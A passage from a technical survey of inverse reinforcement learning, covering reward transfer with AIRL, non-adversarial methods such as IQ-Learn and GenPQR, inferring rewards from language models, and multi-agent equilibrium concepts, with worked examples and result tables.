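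Two harder tests used simulated bodies. In one, a point mass had to reach a goal in a maze, and after training the researchers moved the wall to block the old path. In the other, a four-legged robot called an ant learned to run, and the researchers then disabled and shrank its two front legs. They used each method's learned reward to train a new policy in the changed environment, except for GAIL, whose old policy they reused.

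Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal in the altered maze. The other methods' rewards favoured the blocked path. With AIRL's reward, the disabled ant learned a new gait, turning to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Qureshi, Yip and Boots, 2018) later repeated both tests. Higher scores are better, but the two groups' scores are not on a common scale.

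| Reward or policy | Disabled ant, Fu and colleagues | Disabled ant, Qureshi and colleagues | Altered maze, Qureshi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 | 432.7 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state-only | 130.3 | 175.5 | −8.1 |
| AIRL, state-action | – | 46.1 | −19.3 |
| Trajectory-level method, state-only | −43.4 | – | – |
| GAIL's old policy | −58.8 | – | – |

The state-only reward clearly transfers better than the alternatives. But Fu and colleagues describe the resulting behaviour as optimal or near-optimal, which overstates the ant's performance. In both studies, the learned reward led to about 41% of the score reached with the true reward.

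Qureshi and colleagues blame the missing action costs. The true reward for running penalises large forces at the joints, which a function of the state alone can't express. Their ant moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over after a few steps.

An action-dependent reward can make the method fail completely, as in the earlier corridor. The agent there gets a reward of 1 for each attempt to go right and makes that attempt 73% of the time in all three states. With γ = 0.9, its choices in state 2 imply that h is 1.11 higher in state 3 than in state 1. But its choices in state 1 imply that h rises by 1.11 from state 1 to state 2, and its choices in state 3 imply that h rises by another 1.11 from state 2 to state 3, for a total of 2.22. No state-only g can resolve this contradiction, even though the corridor is deterministic and decomposable.

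Qureshi and colleagues let the reward depend on the action and restrict the shaping term instead. They replace h with an estimate of empowerment, a measure of how strongly the agent's actions influence its next state, and also train the policy to seek states with high empowerment. This raised the ant's score to 348.4, or 81% of the score obtained with the true reward, and the maze score to −7.0. The ant's improvement is large, but they do not prove that the method recovers the true reward. The restriction also assumes that empowerment resembles the demonstrator's value function, which it may not.

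### Imitation without transfer

The 50-demonstration tests in which GAIL beat the trajectory-level method also included AIRL. Fu and colleagues liken these tests to "testing on the training set" because the environment stays the same.

| Task | Trajectory-level method | GAIL | AIRL, state-action | AIRL, state-only | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −261.5 | −226.0 | −204.7 | −221.5 | −179.6 |
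| Ant | 460.6 | 1,358.7 | 1,238.6 | 1,089.3 | 1,537.9 |
| Swimmer | −10.6 | 140.2 | 139.1 | 136.4 | 141.1 |
| HalfCheetah | −670.7 | 1,642.8 | 1,839.8 | 891.9 | 1,811.2 |

AIRL with a state-action reward does about as well as GAIL, so learning a reward need not make imitation worse. The state-only version does much worse on HalfCheetah. The gap was wider still in Qureshi and colleagues' tests, which used 20 demonstrations. The state-only version scored 121 and the state-action version scored 1,826. An observer who wants a transferable reward may therefore have to accept poorer imitation, at least in tasks that penalize actions.

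### Conditions behind the recovery proof

According to Gleave and Toyer, for g to equal the true reward up to a constant, the true reward must depend only on the state, the environment must be deterministic and decomposable, and training must reach a global optimum. AIRL does not guarantee that training will reach one. Fu and colleagues state that all the environments in their experiments are decomposable, but Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard robot simulations and Atari games are decomposable.

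Fu and colleagues state their first theorem for random environments as well, but their proof fails there because it treats every possible next state as if the agent could choose it. If every action leads to every state with equal probability, for example, all states are linked, yet the agent behaves the same way under any state-only reward.

Splitting f into g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) also fails when outcomes are random. Suppose that, from the same state, a careful action reaches a goal 90% of the time and a careless one 50% of the time. The two actions have different advantages, but f has the same value whenever either action reaches the goal. Fu and colleagues suggest treating f as an estimate of the advantage based on a single outcome. This estimate may be very noisy.

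Another gap is that AIRL trains only on the steps before the agent enters the absorbing state that ends an episode, so it never learns a reward for that state. Adding a constant to g can then change which behavior is best, as it could with GAIL's rewards. If each step in a maze has a true reward of −1 and g is too high by 2, each step gets a reward of 1, and the agent does best by never finishing.

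Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider decomposability too restrictive and propose a different condition. Let P be the matrix of state-transition probabilities under the demonstrator's policy, and I the identity matrix. They claim that, as γ approaches 1, the reward is determined up to a constant if P − I has rank one less than the number of states. They prove that large random matrices almost always meet this condition, and conclude that poor transfer comes from the training algorithm rather than AIRL itself.

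The condition can't be sufficient as stated, because the three rooms meet it and yet we can raise the hall's reward and lower those of the other two rooms without changing the demonstrator's behaviour. The calculation averages over the demonstrator's actions, which discards the comparison between actions that Fu and colleagues' proof relies on. The random matrices also differ from most environments because they let the agent move from almost any state to almost any other in one step.

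### Repairs for chance and for complex tasks

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, change the shaping term to suit random environments. They learn a model of the transition probabilities and replace h(s′) with its average over the next states that the model predicts:

f(s, a) = g(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s).

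The careful and careless actions can now have different values of f, because the model gives them different chances of reaching the goal. If the model is right, this form can match the soft advantage exactly. Zhan and colleagues bound the error in the reward by the product of the model's error, the largest possible reward, the number of states and γ/(1 − γ). With 100 states and γ = 0.99, the last two factors multiply to 9,900, so the bound is informative only if the model is extremely accurate.

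The experiments used simulated robots with random noise in the dynamics. With ten demonstrations, the method scored 2,509 on Walker and 889 on HalfCheetah, compared with 1,171 and 464 for AIRL, even though AIRL had ten times as much interaction with the environment. The new method also used a more efficient reinforcement-learning algorithm and trained on data from its own model, so the shaping term accounts for only part of the improvement. The experiments measured imitation, not transfer. Because g may depend on the action here, the theorems on disentangled rewards do not guarantee that g would transfer to new dynamics.

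*oIRL* (2020) addresses tasks with several stages. It divides the policy into options, smaller policies that each run until a stopping rule ends them, and learns a separate state-only reward for each. On an ant with one shortened leg, oIRL with four options scored 167.1, compared with 134.3 for AIRL and 335.4 for training on the true reward. On an ant with legs twice as long, the scores were −1.7, −11.6 and 142.9, respectively. In a maze with a moved gap, the score rose from 0.64 to 0.81 out of 1.

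However, these tests ran the trained policy directly in the new environment instead of training a new policy there on the learned reward. They are evidence that options make policies more robust, but they do not test whether the rewards transfer.

### Later evidence on transfer

The choice of reinforcement-learning algorithm seems to affect transfer, though the rank condition does not establish why. Zhang and colleagues compared proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from the current policy's recent experience, with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses older experience. They argue that reusing experience makes the learned reward less stable but helps an agent train on a finished reward in a new environment.

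The experiments tested combinations of PPO and SAC on three changes to a maze and two changes to the ant, with five random seeds each. Learning the reward with PPO and then training a new policy with SAC gave results close to those from training on the true reward in all five cases. Learning the reward with SAC gave poor results whichever algorithm trained the new policy.

This is more encouraging than the 41% on the disabled ant, but it may not show that g alone transfers. As printed, their algorithm trains the new policy on the discriminator's full reward, f − log π, which still contains the shaping term and the old policy's probabilities, and the experiments may have done the same.

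Changing the demonstrations the observer sees may be a safer way to get a transferable reward than changing the discriminator. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives sufficient conditions for a learned reward to lead to the right policy under new transition probabilities. The guarantee covers only small changes to the environment when there is one demonstrator, but it covers any change when at least two demonstrators share a reward and act under sufficiently different dynamics. The paper also gives an algorithm that learns such rewards from a finite number of demonstrations, whereas earlier guarantees assumed that the observer knew each demonstrator's policy exactly.

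## Methods without an adversarial game, and their use on language models

AIRL can recover a transferable reward, but it still trains a policy and a classifier against each other, which makes training unstable. Three later methods keep the maximum-causal-entropy model and drop the classifier. One searches over soft action values, another over rewards, and the third starts from an estimate of the demonstrator's policy.

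### One function for both reward and policy

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, start from the same problem as GAIL, where every candidate reward requires a search for its best policy. They avoid that search by looking for soft action values Q(s, a) instead of rewards. Any choice of Q determines the soft state value V and the soft policy, as in soft value iteration, and rearranging the soft Bellman equation gives the reward:

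r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)].

The policy is automatically optimal for the reward, so no contest between them remains. The method then maximises

E_D[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − c r(sₜ, aₜ)² ) ] − E[V(s₀)],

where c sets a penalty on large rewards. This expression is concave in the table of Q values, although not in the weights of a neural network.

With c = 0, the expression is the likelihood of the causal model. If Q is unrestricted, maximising this likelihood only copies the demonstrator's action probabilities, as behavioural cloning does. The penalty makes the result depend on the environment, because r depends on the states that follow an action. It also makes the predicted action probabilities match the demonstrator's less exactly. In the earlier example with a motorway and two local routes, c = 0.1 lowers the predicted motorway share from 70% to 64.6% and the motorway's reward advantage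 from 1.54 to 1.29.

IQ-Learn needs recorded transitions (s, a, s′). One version uses only the demonstrations, and another adds the learner's own experience. Both produce a policy and assign each transition the reward Q(s, a) − γV(s′).

IQ-Learn scored 5,227 on the simulated humanoid after training on a single demonstration, compared with 233 for GAIL and 5,313 for the demonstrator. With 20 demonstrations on Atari games, it matched the demonstrator on Space Invaders and came close on Pong and Breakout, while GAIL performed near the level of random play. On Hopper, the learned rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.99. But Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the learned rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, which makes them hard to reuse in other environments.

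The demonstrations also provide little information about Q for actions that the demonstrator avoids. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 method by Kang and colleagues, GLADIUS, that addresses this by assuming a known reward for one action in each state. It also trains a second network to predict the average value of the next state. This matters when outcomes are random, because a squared error computed from single outcomes includes the variance of the next state's value. Without a correction, the method would count this variance as error in Q.

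### Alternating policy and reward steps

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, keep an explicit reward r_θ and maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations. The original algorithm replans completely after each change to θ. Theirs does only a little planning each time:

1. Estimate the soft action values of the current policy under the current reward.
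2. Replace the policy with one proportional to exp(Q).
3. Draw one demonstration and one trajectory from the new policy.
4. Compute Σₜ γᵗ∇r_θ(sₜ, aₜ) along each, and move θ a small step in the direction of the demonstration's total minus the policy's.

Guided cost learning also interleaved the two kinds of update, but it needed importance weights and had no convergence proof. Here the policy's own trajectories replace the estimate of the partition function. But step 4 gives the right gradient only if the policy is optimal for the current reward, which it usually isn't after one update.

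The proof limits how far the policy can lag behind. Let eₖ be the largest error in the soft action values at round k. Each policy update shrinks the old error by a factor of γ, while each reward step adds at most some amount d:

eₖ ≤ γeₖ₋₁ + d.

The error bound therefore settles at d/(1 − γ), which is 0.1 when γ = 0.9 and d = 0.01. Since d is proportional to the size of the reward step, smaller steps keep the policy closer to optimal. If the step size is proportional to 1/√K over K rounds, the average error in the log policy and the average squared gradient both shrink in proportion to 1/√K.

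For a linear reward, the likelihood is concave, so the algorithm approaches the maximum-entropy solution. For a neural network, the theorem guarantees only that the algorithm reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero, which may be a poor solution. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) extends the theory to global optimality for neural-network rewards, but only when the network is sufficiently wide.

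The next table compares scores from a single demonstration. The Zeng columns all use the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, soft actor-critic.

| Robot | GAIL, Garg | IQ-Learn, Garg | GAIL, Zeng | IQ-Learn, Zeng | Single-loop likelihood, Zeng |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,546 | 2,816 | 2,981 | 3,122 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,080 | 5,077 | 3,302 | 4,176 | 4,087 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 5,134 | 1,113 | 3,961 | 4,505 |
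| Humanoid | 233 | 5,227 | 3,016 | – | 5,241 |

Zeng and colleagues found IQ-Learn unstable and could not reproduce its published results on the humanoid task. GAIL's score on that task differs by a factor of 13 between their paper and the IQ-Learn paper, so the choice of implementation can matter more than the choice between the newer methods.

The stronger evidence for the single-loop method comes from transfer. Zeng and colleagues learned state-only rewards on a healthy ant and used them to train a new policy for an ant with disabled legs. The new policy scored 187.7 with their reward, or 59% of the 320.2 reached with the true reward, and −1.0 with IQ-Learn's reward. They list 130.3 for AIRL, the same score that Fu and colleagues had published, so it may come from a different experimental set-up. The single-loop method needs to interact with the environment throughout training.

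### Classification followed by regression

Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, remove reinforcement learning from the procedure. They start with the reward log π(a | s), which fits any soft demonstrator but only copies the policy, and then choose a more useful reward from the family that Cao and colleagues described.

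To make the choice unique, the observer specifies one fact about the reward in each state. Let μ(a | s) be a chosen distribution over actions and g(s) a chosen number. The condition is that the average reward under μ equals g(s):

Σₐ μ(a | s) r(s, a) = g(s).

For example, an analyst might assume that doing nothing always earns zero. The method, which the paper calls GenPQR, then has three steps:

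1. Train a classifier to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. Its log probabilities estimate log π(a | s).
2. Solve Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) − g(s) + γE[Σ μ(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)], where the sum runs over the next action a′.
3. Compute r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ μ(a′ | s) Q(s, a′) + g(s), again summing over a′.

The equation in step 2 contains no hard or soft maximum because μ is fixed. This makes it linear, and a series of ordinary regressions can solve it. Each regression uses the state and action to predict the right-hand side, which is computed from the previous estimate of Q.

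In the corridor example, the agent goes right 73% of the time, so log π is −0.31 for right and −1.31 for left. If the observer assumes that going left earns zero and γ = 0.9, Q for left is −1.31/0.1 = −13.13 in every state, and Q for right is −0.31 + 0.9 × (−13.13) = −12.13. Subtracting the value for left gives the true rewards, 1 for right and 0 for left. But the calculation would have given the same answer if the shaped rewards from the corridor table had been the true ones, because the behaviour is the same. Rawat and Rust call such an assumption "far from innocuous", since a wrong one can still fit the observed behaviour perfectly but predict behaviour badly in a new environment.

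Earlier IRL methods also used classification. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes SCIRL, which trained a classifier whose scores were action values built from feature expectations, and CSI, an extension that added regression. GenPQR does not need a linear reward, and its first step can use any classifier that outputs probabilities.

The method does need demonstrations that cover the relevant states and actions. The error bound grows with 1/(1 − γ) and becomes large when some actions are very rare. Mistaking a probability of 0.1% for 1% changes log π by 2.3, and few datasets contain enough rare actions to rule out such an error.

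Van der Laan and colleagues compared GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method. DeepPQR relies on a single action with a known reward and estimates part of its solution only from the times the demonstrator took that action. With 200 trajectories in which that action was rare, the mean squared error in the reward was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a more common action, the errors were 0.60 and 0.70. With 40 available actions, DeepPQR's error exceeded 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

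A further test added data that recorded outcomes but not actions. The average outcome in each state served as g(s), and the demonstrator's own policy served as μ. With 5,000 of these trajectories, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 when GenPQR relied on the single known action. All these tests used synthetic data that satisfied the assumed condition, so they don't show how much accuracy is lost when the condition is false.

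Rawat and Rust point out that learning from recorded transitions also assumes that demonstrators know how their environment works. A commuter who avoids the motorway because they wrongly believe it is always jammed would appear to dislike motorways.

Two papers from 2026 change what the observer infers. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) learn a distribution of rewards for each state and action, because signals such as dopamine release vary between trials. They compare whole distributions of returns, since averages don't show how much a reward varies. In *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026) assume that the demonstrator wants to reach one goal state, so inferring the reward means inferring that goal. They prove that ignoring differences in Z between goals can lead the observer to infer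 the wrong one.

### A text as a trajectory

A language model writes a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. If the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, each action has exactly one result, which is the same text with that token added. The path model and the causal model therefore coincide. For a prompt x and γ = 1, both give

P(text | x) = exp(r(text)) / Z(x),

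where r(text) is the total reward of the text's tokens and Z(x) sums over all possible continuations.

A language model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities. These probabilities have the same form as the maximum-entropy policy π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), with the logits as Q. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example texts by raising the log probability of each token in them. This is behavioural cloning, and it also maximises the maximum-entropy likelihood when the reward is unrestricted. The resulting reward can be log π itself, in which case IRL adds nothing to fine-tuning.

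Adding the same number to every logit at one position leaves the probabilities unchanged, so fine-tuning does not determine V(s). Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this freedom to connect each position to the next. They rewrite IQ-Learn's objective as minimising

E_D[ −log π(a | s) + β( log π(a | s) + V(s) − γV(s′) )² ].

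The expression inside the squared bracket is the implied reward. With β = 0, the objective is ordinary fine-tuning. A larger β favours models in which the fall in value from one position to the next matches the token's negative log-probability. For instance, if γ = 1 and a token has probability 1/2, the penalty is zero when V falls from 2 to about 1.31.

### Learning rewards from example texts

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested IQ-Learn on summarisation, school mathematics and translation, using T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters and a small version of PaLM 2. These models are small by current standards. IQ-Learn slightly improved task performance and increased the variety of the models' answers by a larger amount. On the smallest summarisation datasets, ordinary fine-tuning began to overfit and its performance declined, which did not happen with IQ-Learn.

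An update of the smallest T5 model took 189 milliseconds with ordinary fine-tuning, 196 with IQ-Learn and 451 with GAIL. Generating new text for training would have added another 443 milliseconds, but IQ-Learn could train on the fixed examples instead. GAIL had to start from an already fine-tuned T5 model and was very hard to stabilise on PaLM 2.

Training IQ-Learn on the model's own texts as well increased variety but barely improved performance. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest this is because a model can't take back a token, so it has little chance to learn to recover from mistakes. An earlier method, SequenceMatch, gave the model an extra token that let it change what it had just written.

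The learned reward contains some information about quality. On generated summaries, the total reward had a rank correlation of 0.64 with a standard measure of word overlap with reference summaries. The correlation was 0.43 with a similar measure for translation, and 0.17 with correct answers in mathematics. With ordinary fine-tuning, all of these correlations were close to zero. The two higher correlations are with measures of similarity to example texts, which is close to what the method learns from. The weak correlation in mathematics suggests that the reward is less informative about whether an answer is correct.

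### Reconstructing a tuned model's reward

Developers tune language models by reinforcement learning, often with a reward based on people's preferences between answers. An outsider who sees only the answers might try to infer that reward. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) tested this on models whose reward they knew. They tuned models with 135 to 410 million parameters to avoid toxic language, using an existing toxicity classifier as the reward.

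For each of 20,000 prompts, they then collected one answer from the original model and one from the tuned model, and treated the tuned model's answer as the preferred one. Their maximum-entropy version treats each pair as a choice between two options, with the probability of the preferred answer given by

exp(r⁺) / (exp(r⁺) + exp(r⁻)),

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the rewards of the tuned and original models' answers. The reward applies to a whole answer, so the method does not need to divide it among tokens.

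Their own method focuses more on pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or almost equally. It adds a second component to the reward and requires a clearer preference on those pairs. When they used the reconstructed reward to tune an original model again, about 6% of its outputs were toxic, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the true reward.

A reward that classifies answers well can still be a poor reconstruction of the true reward. The next table shows results for the 410-million-parameter model. AUC measures how well a reward ranks acceptable answers above toxic ones. The last column shows the distance from the true reward after adjusting for scale, where 0 is a perfect match and 2 is an exact reversal.

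| Maximum-entropy version | AUC | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Extra attention, difficult pairs found with true labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Extra attention, difficult pairs found without labels | 0.922 | 0.822 |

In Patel and colleagues' table, the version that uses toxicity labels comes closest to the true reward, although their text says the version without labels has the lowest distance. An outsider trying to discover an unknown aim would not have these labels.

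Even knowing the exact probability of every answer would not be enough to determine how to divide an answer's reward among its tokens or how answers to different prompts compare.

The observer also needs the original model, because tuning usually penalises departures from it. If training fully optimises the reward minus a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, the tuned probability of an answer is proportional to its original probability times exp(r), where r is the reward divided by the penalty coefficient. Suppose a polite answer rises from 1% to 8% while a rude one falls from 4% to 2%. The difference in r is log 8 − log ½ = 2.77. An observer with only the tuned model would infer log 4 = 1.39, half as much. If training stopped early, the estimate of 2.77 would also be distorted.

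A successful reconstruction of the reward can show which kinds of answer the tuning made more likely, and an observer can test it on new prompts. It can't establish that the model has an aim, because any text generator, even one that draws words from a frequency table, perfectly fits the reward log π, where π is the generator's own output distribution.

The prompts also limit the conclusion. Patel and colleagues chose prompts likely to provoke toxic answers, and they acknowledge that the reward may miss the model's broader preferences. A model that avoids toxic language only on such prompts would yield the same reconstructed reward as one that avoids it everywhere.

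## Several demonstrators: equilibrium in place of optimality

Every method so far compares an agent's behaviour with the best that agent could do. When several agents interact, the best action for each depends on what the others do. Suppose Ana and Ben want to meet at a station with two exits, A and B, and must each pick one without contacting the other. Both earn 1 if they pick the same exit and 0 if they don't. If Ben picks A nine times out of ten, A is worth 0.9 to Ana and B is worth 0.1. If he picks B nine times out of ten, the values swap. An observer therefore can't call Ana's choice optimal, or even nearly optimal, without an assumption about how her behaviour and Ben's are related. Game theorists call such an assumption an equilibrium concept.

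The general setting is a Markov game, which extends the MDP to N agents. In state s all agents act at once. Their joint action a = (a₁, …, a_N) determines the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of the next state, and agent i receives reward rᵢ(s, a). Each agent tries to maximise its own expected return. With one agent this is an ordinary MDP, and with one state and one step it is a one-shot game such as the choice of exits. Below, a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of all agents except i.

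### Nash and correlated equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, the agents choose independently and each policy is a best reply to the others, so no agent can increase its expected reward by changing its policy alone. The exit game has three Nash equilibria. Ana and Ben can both always pick A, both always pick B, or each toss a fair coin to choose. When both toss coins, either exit gives each of them an expected reward of 0.5, so neither gains by changing.

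A correlated equilibrium drops the requirement of independence. One can picture a signal that draws a joint action from a distribution π(a) and tells each agent only its own part. The distribution is an equilibrium if no agent gains by disobeying. For every agent i, every recommended action x and every alternative y,

Σ π(x, a₋ᵢ) [ rᵢ(y, a₋ᵢ) − rᵢ(x, a₋ᵢ) ] ≤ 0, summed over a₋ᵢ.

The standard example of a correlated equilibrium is a traffic light. A driver who sees red does best to stop, given that the others go on green. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. In a Markov game, correlated equilibrium is defined using expected returns instead of rewards.

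*Maximum Causal Entropy Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2011) uses the game of Chicken to show how little this condition restricts the players' behaviour. Two drivers head towards each other. If both stay on course, they crash and earn 0 each. If both swerve, they earn 3 each. If only one swerves, that driver earns 1 and the other earns 4. In one correlated equilibrium, the first driver always stays and the second always swerves. In another, each of the three outcomes without a crash has probability one third. A driver told to swerve then knows the other is equally likely to stay or swerve, so both actions earn 2 on average and disobeying gains nothing. Giving each of the four outcomes probability one quarter is also an equilibrium.

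Neither concept allows for mistakes, because an action that earns even slightly less than the best one has probability zero. If Ana and Ben are in the equilibrium where both always pick A, a single trip to exit B gives the whole set of observations probability zero. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) gives this as the reason for not building IRL on either concept.

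People depart from Nash play. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) describes the centipede game, in which the first player can take $4 and leave $1 for the other, or pass. After a pass, the second player can take $8 and leave $2, and so on for a known number of rounds. In every Nash equilibrium the first player takes the money at once, because each player expects the other to take it in the next round. In laboratory experiments, fewer than 10% of first players did so. Some of those who passed may have been generous rather than mistaken, but a model that rules out passing can't fit their behaviour in either case.

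Nash equilibria are also hard to compute. *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (2026) notes that finding one is PPAD-hard even in one-shot games, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast algorithm. Linear programming can, however, find a correlated equilibrium of a one-shot game efficiently.

### Quantal response equilibrium

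McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, replaced best replies with noisy ones. In the usual logit version, each agent chooses independently with probabilities

πᵢ(aᵢ) = exp(λ E[rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)]) / Σ exp(λ E[rᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)]), summed over the alternatives a′ᵢ,

where the average E is over the other agents' random choices. This is the soft choice rule from the single-agent model, with the same rationality parameter λ. The difference is that each agent's probabilities now appear in the other agents' averages, so all the equations must hold together. As λ grows, the solutions approach Nash equilibria.

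For Ana and Ben, with λ = 1, the calculation is short:

1. If Ben picks A with probability q, Ana expects q from exit A and 1 − q from exit B.
2. She therefore picks A with probability p = exp(q) / (exp(q) + exp(1 − q)) = 1 / (1 + exp(1 − 2q)). Ben's q depends on p in the same way.
3. Setting p = q = 1/2 solves both equations. No other solution exists, because a change in q moves p by at most half as much, and the reverse.
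4. They meet with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = 50%.

So at this level of noise they do no better than chance. Once λ exceeds 2, more equilibria appear. In one equilibrium at λ = 3, for example, both pick A 93% of the time and they meet 87% of the time.

*Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) extends quantal response equilibrium to games with several steps. For two-player zero-sum games, *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) obtains the equilibrium from a single problem in which one player maximises and the other minimises the same payoff, and each gets a bonus for the entropy of their own choices. *Soft-Bellman Equilibrium in Affine Markov Games* (2023) uses causal entropy in the same role for a class of Markov games with more players.

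Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, object that the general theory can fit any behaviour in any one-shot game. If the noise comes from private shocks, as in the economic model of single-agent choice, a suitable distribution of shocks will make any action look attractive. Goeree and colleagues reply that applied work assumes independent, identically distributed shocks, which make the better of two actions at least as likely to be chosen. This answers the objection when the experimenter sets the payoffs, but it helps less in IRL, where the rewards are also unknown. Even the logit version fits any independent play in a one-shot game if each agent's reward is the log of its own action probabilities.

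### Maximum entropy with no more regret than the data

*Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011) introduced the first maximum-entropy method for inferring what several players want, without assuming a specific model of their errors. It assumes a one-shot game in which all players weigh features alike, so that rᵢ(a) = θ·φᵢ(a) with one unknown θ. The method considers how much the players would regret their behaviour rather than how good that behaviour is.

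Let f be a deviation, a rule by which one player switches from action x to action y whenever x comes up. If P is a distribution over joint actions, the average change in that player's features is

R_f(P) = E_P[ φᵢ(f(a)) − φᵢ(a) ].

The regret for f is θ·R_f(P), the reward that the player misses by not switching. In a correlated equilibrium no deviation has positive regret. Waugh and colleagues do not require this of the players, only that they prefer joint behaviour whose largest regret is smaller. Since θ is unknown, a prediction P must have no more regret than the demonstrated behaviour P_D under any θ:

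max_f θ·R_f(P) ≤ max_f θ·R_f(P_D) for all θ.

This is an infinite list of conditions, but it reduces to a finite one. For every deviation f, the vector R_f(P) must be a weighted average of the observed vectors:

R_f(P) = Σ_g η_f(g) R_g(P_D), with weights η_f(g) that are non-negative and sum to one.

If R_f(P) is such an average, then θ·R_f(P) can't exceed the largest observed value for any θ. If it isn't, some θ separates it from all the observed vectors, and under that θ the prediction has more regret than the data. Waugh and colleagues call the set of distributions that meet this condition the inverse correlated equilibrium polytope, and choose the member with the highest entropy. As in the single-agent case, this choice minimises the worst-case log loss. If the deviations include every way of remapping a player's actions, and the demonstrated behaviour was within ε of a correlated equilibrium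 under the true reward, then the prediction is too.

Introducing multipliers for the constraints gives the dual problem, which is to choose one vector θ_f per deviation to minimise

Σ_f max_g θ_f·R_g(P_D) + log Z,

where Z makes the following probabilities sum to one:

P(a) = exp( −Σ_f θ_f·(φᵢ(f(a)) − φᵢ(a)) ) / Z.

Here a joint action is likely if the players would not regret it, whereas in the path model a trajectory is likely if its return is high. The gradient for θ_f is again the difference between data and model, in this case the observed regret vector of whichever deviation looks best under θ_f minus the predicted vector R_f(P). The multipliers act as reward weights, with a separate set for each deviation. Waugh and colleagues suggest a weighted average of these sets as an estimate of the players' θ, though their guarantees cover predicted behaviour and not this estimate.

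The regret constraints can discard much of what the observer saw. Suppose Ana and Ben meet 80% of the time, with 40% at each exit, and the only feature is 1 for meeting. Switching from A to B would change Ana's average feature by 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, and so would every other switch. Leaving an action as it is also counts as a deviation, with a change of 0, so any changes between −0.3 and 0 are allowed. Two independent coin tosses give exactly 0 and have the highest entropy, so the method predicts that Ana and Ben meet half the time. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2013), in an extended version of the paper, acknowledge that correlated equilibria can differ greatly in total reward and that the regret constraints ignore this. They fix the problem by also matching each player's average features, as Abbeel and Ng did for one agent, which restores the 80%.

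### Drivers, students and hotels

The method needs only the averages R_f(P_D), not the probability of every joint action. By the bound in the 2011 paper, the number of observations that is enough to estimate these averages accurately grows with the logarithm of the number of deviations and features. For seven drivers with four routes each and four features, about 2,000 observations guarantee, with 95% confidence, that every average is accurate to within a tenth of the largest possible regret. Doubling the number of drivers increases the number of joint actions from 16,384 to 268 million, but raises the bound only to about 2,100 observations. Computing Z still requires summing over all joint actions, unless the game has a special structure.

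Waugh and colleagues simulated such a game, in which seven drivers going home care mainly about travel time and slightly about fuel. The method came close to its best accuracy after 16 observations. Counting joint actions overtook it only after about 10,000. The method could never match the simulated drivers' behaviour exactly, because they followed a correlated equilibrium that maximised their total reward, and the regret constraints can't capture that maximisation.

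They then changed the game and predicted behaviour in it without new observations. They compared these predictions with those of a logistic model, which gives higher probability to joint actions with attractive features but ignores what each driver could gain by switching.

| Change to the game | Log loss, logistic model | Log loss, regret method |
|---|---|---|
| New motorway | 4.177 | 3.093 |
| Eighth driver | 4.060 | 3.477 |
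| Drivers care more about fuel | 3.498 | 3.137 |
| Roadworks on the main road | 3.345 | 2.965 |

The true distribution scores about 2.7 and uniform guessing about 6.8. The second figure is puzzling because uniform guessing among 16,384 joint actions should score 14 bits. The table is therefore safer to use as a ranking than as a measure of absolute accuracy.

The extended paper adds data from a laboratory game in which four students decided in each round whether to enter a market whose average payoff fell with every entrant. When the expected payoff was the only feature, the regret method beat the logistic model at every sample size. When Waugh and colleagues added summaries of earlier rounds as features, the gap narrowed, and the logistic model did better with little data. Apparently, the players' recent history also reflected much of what had looked like strategy.

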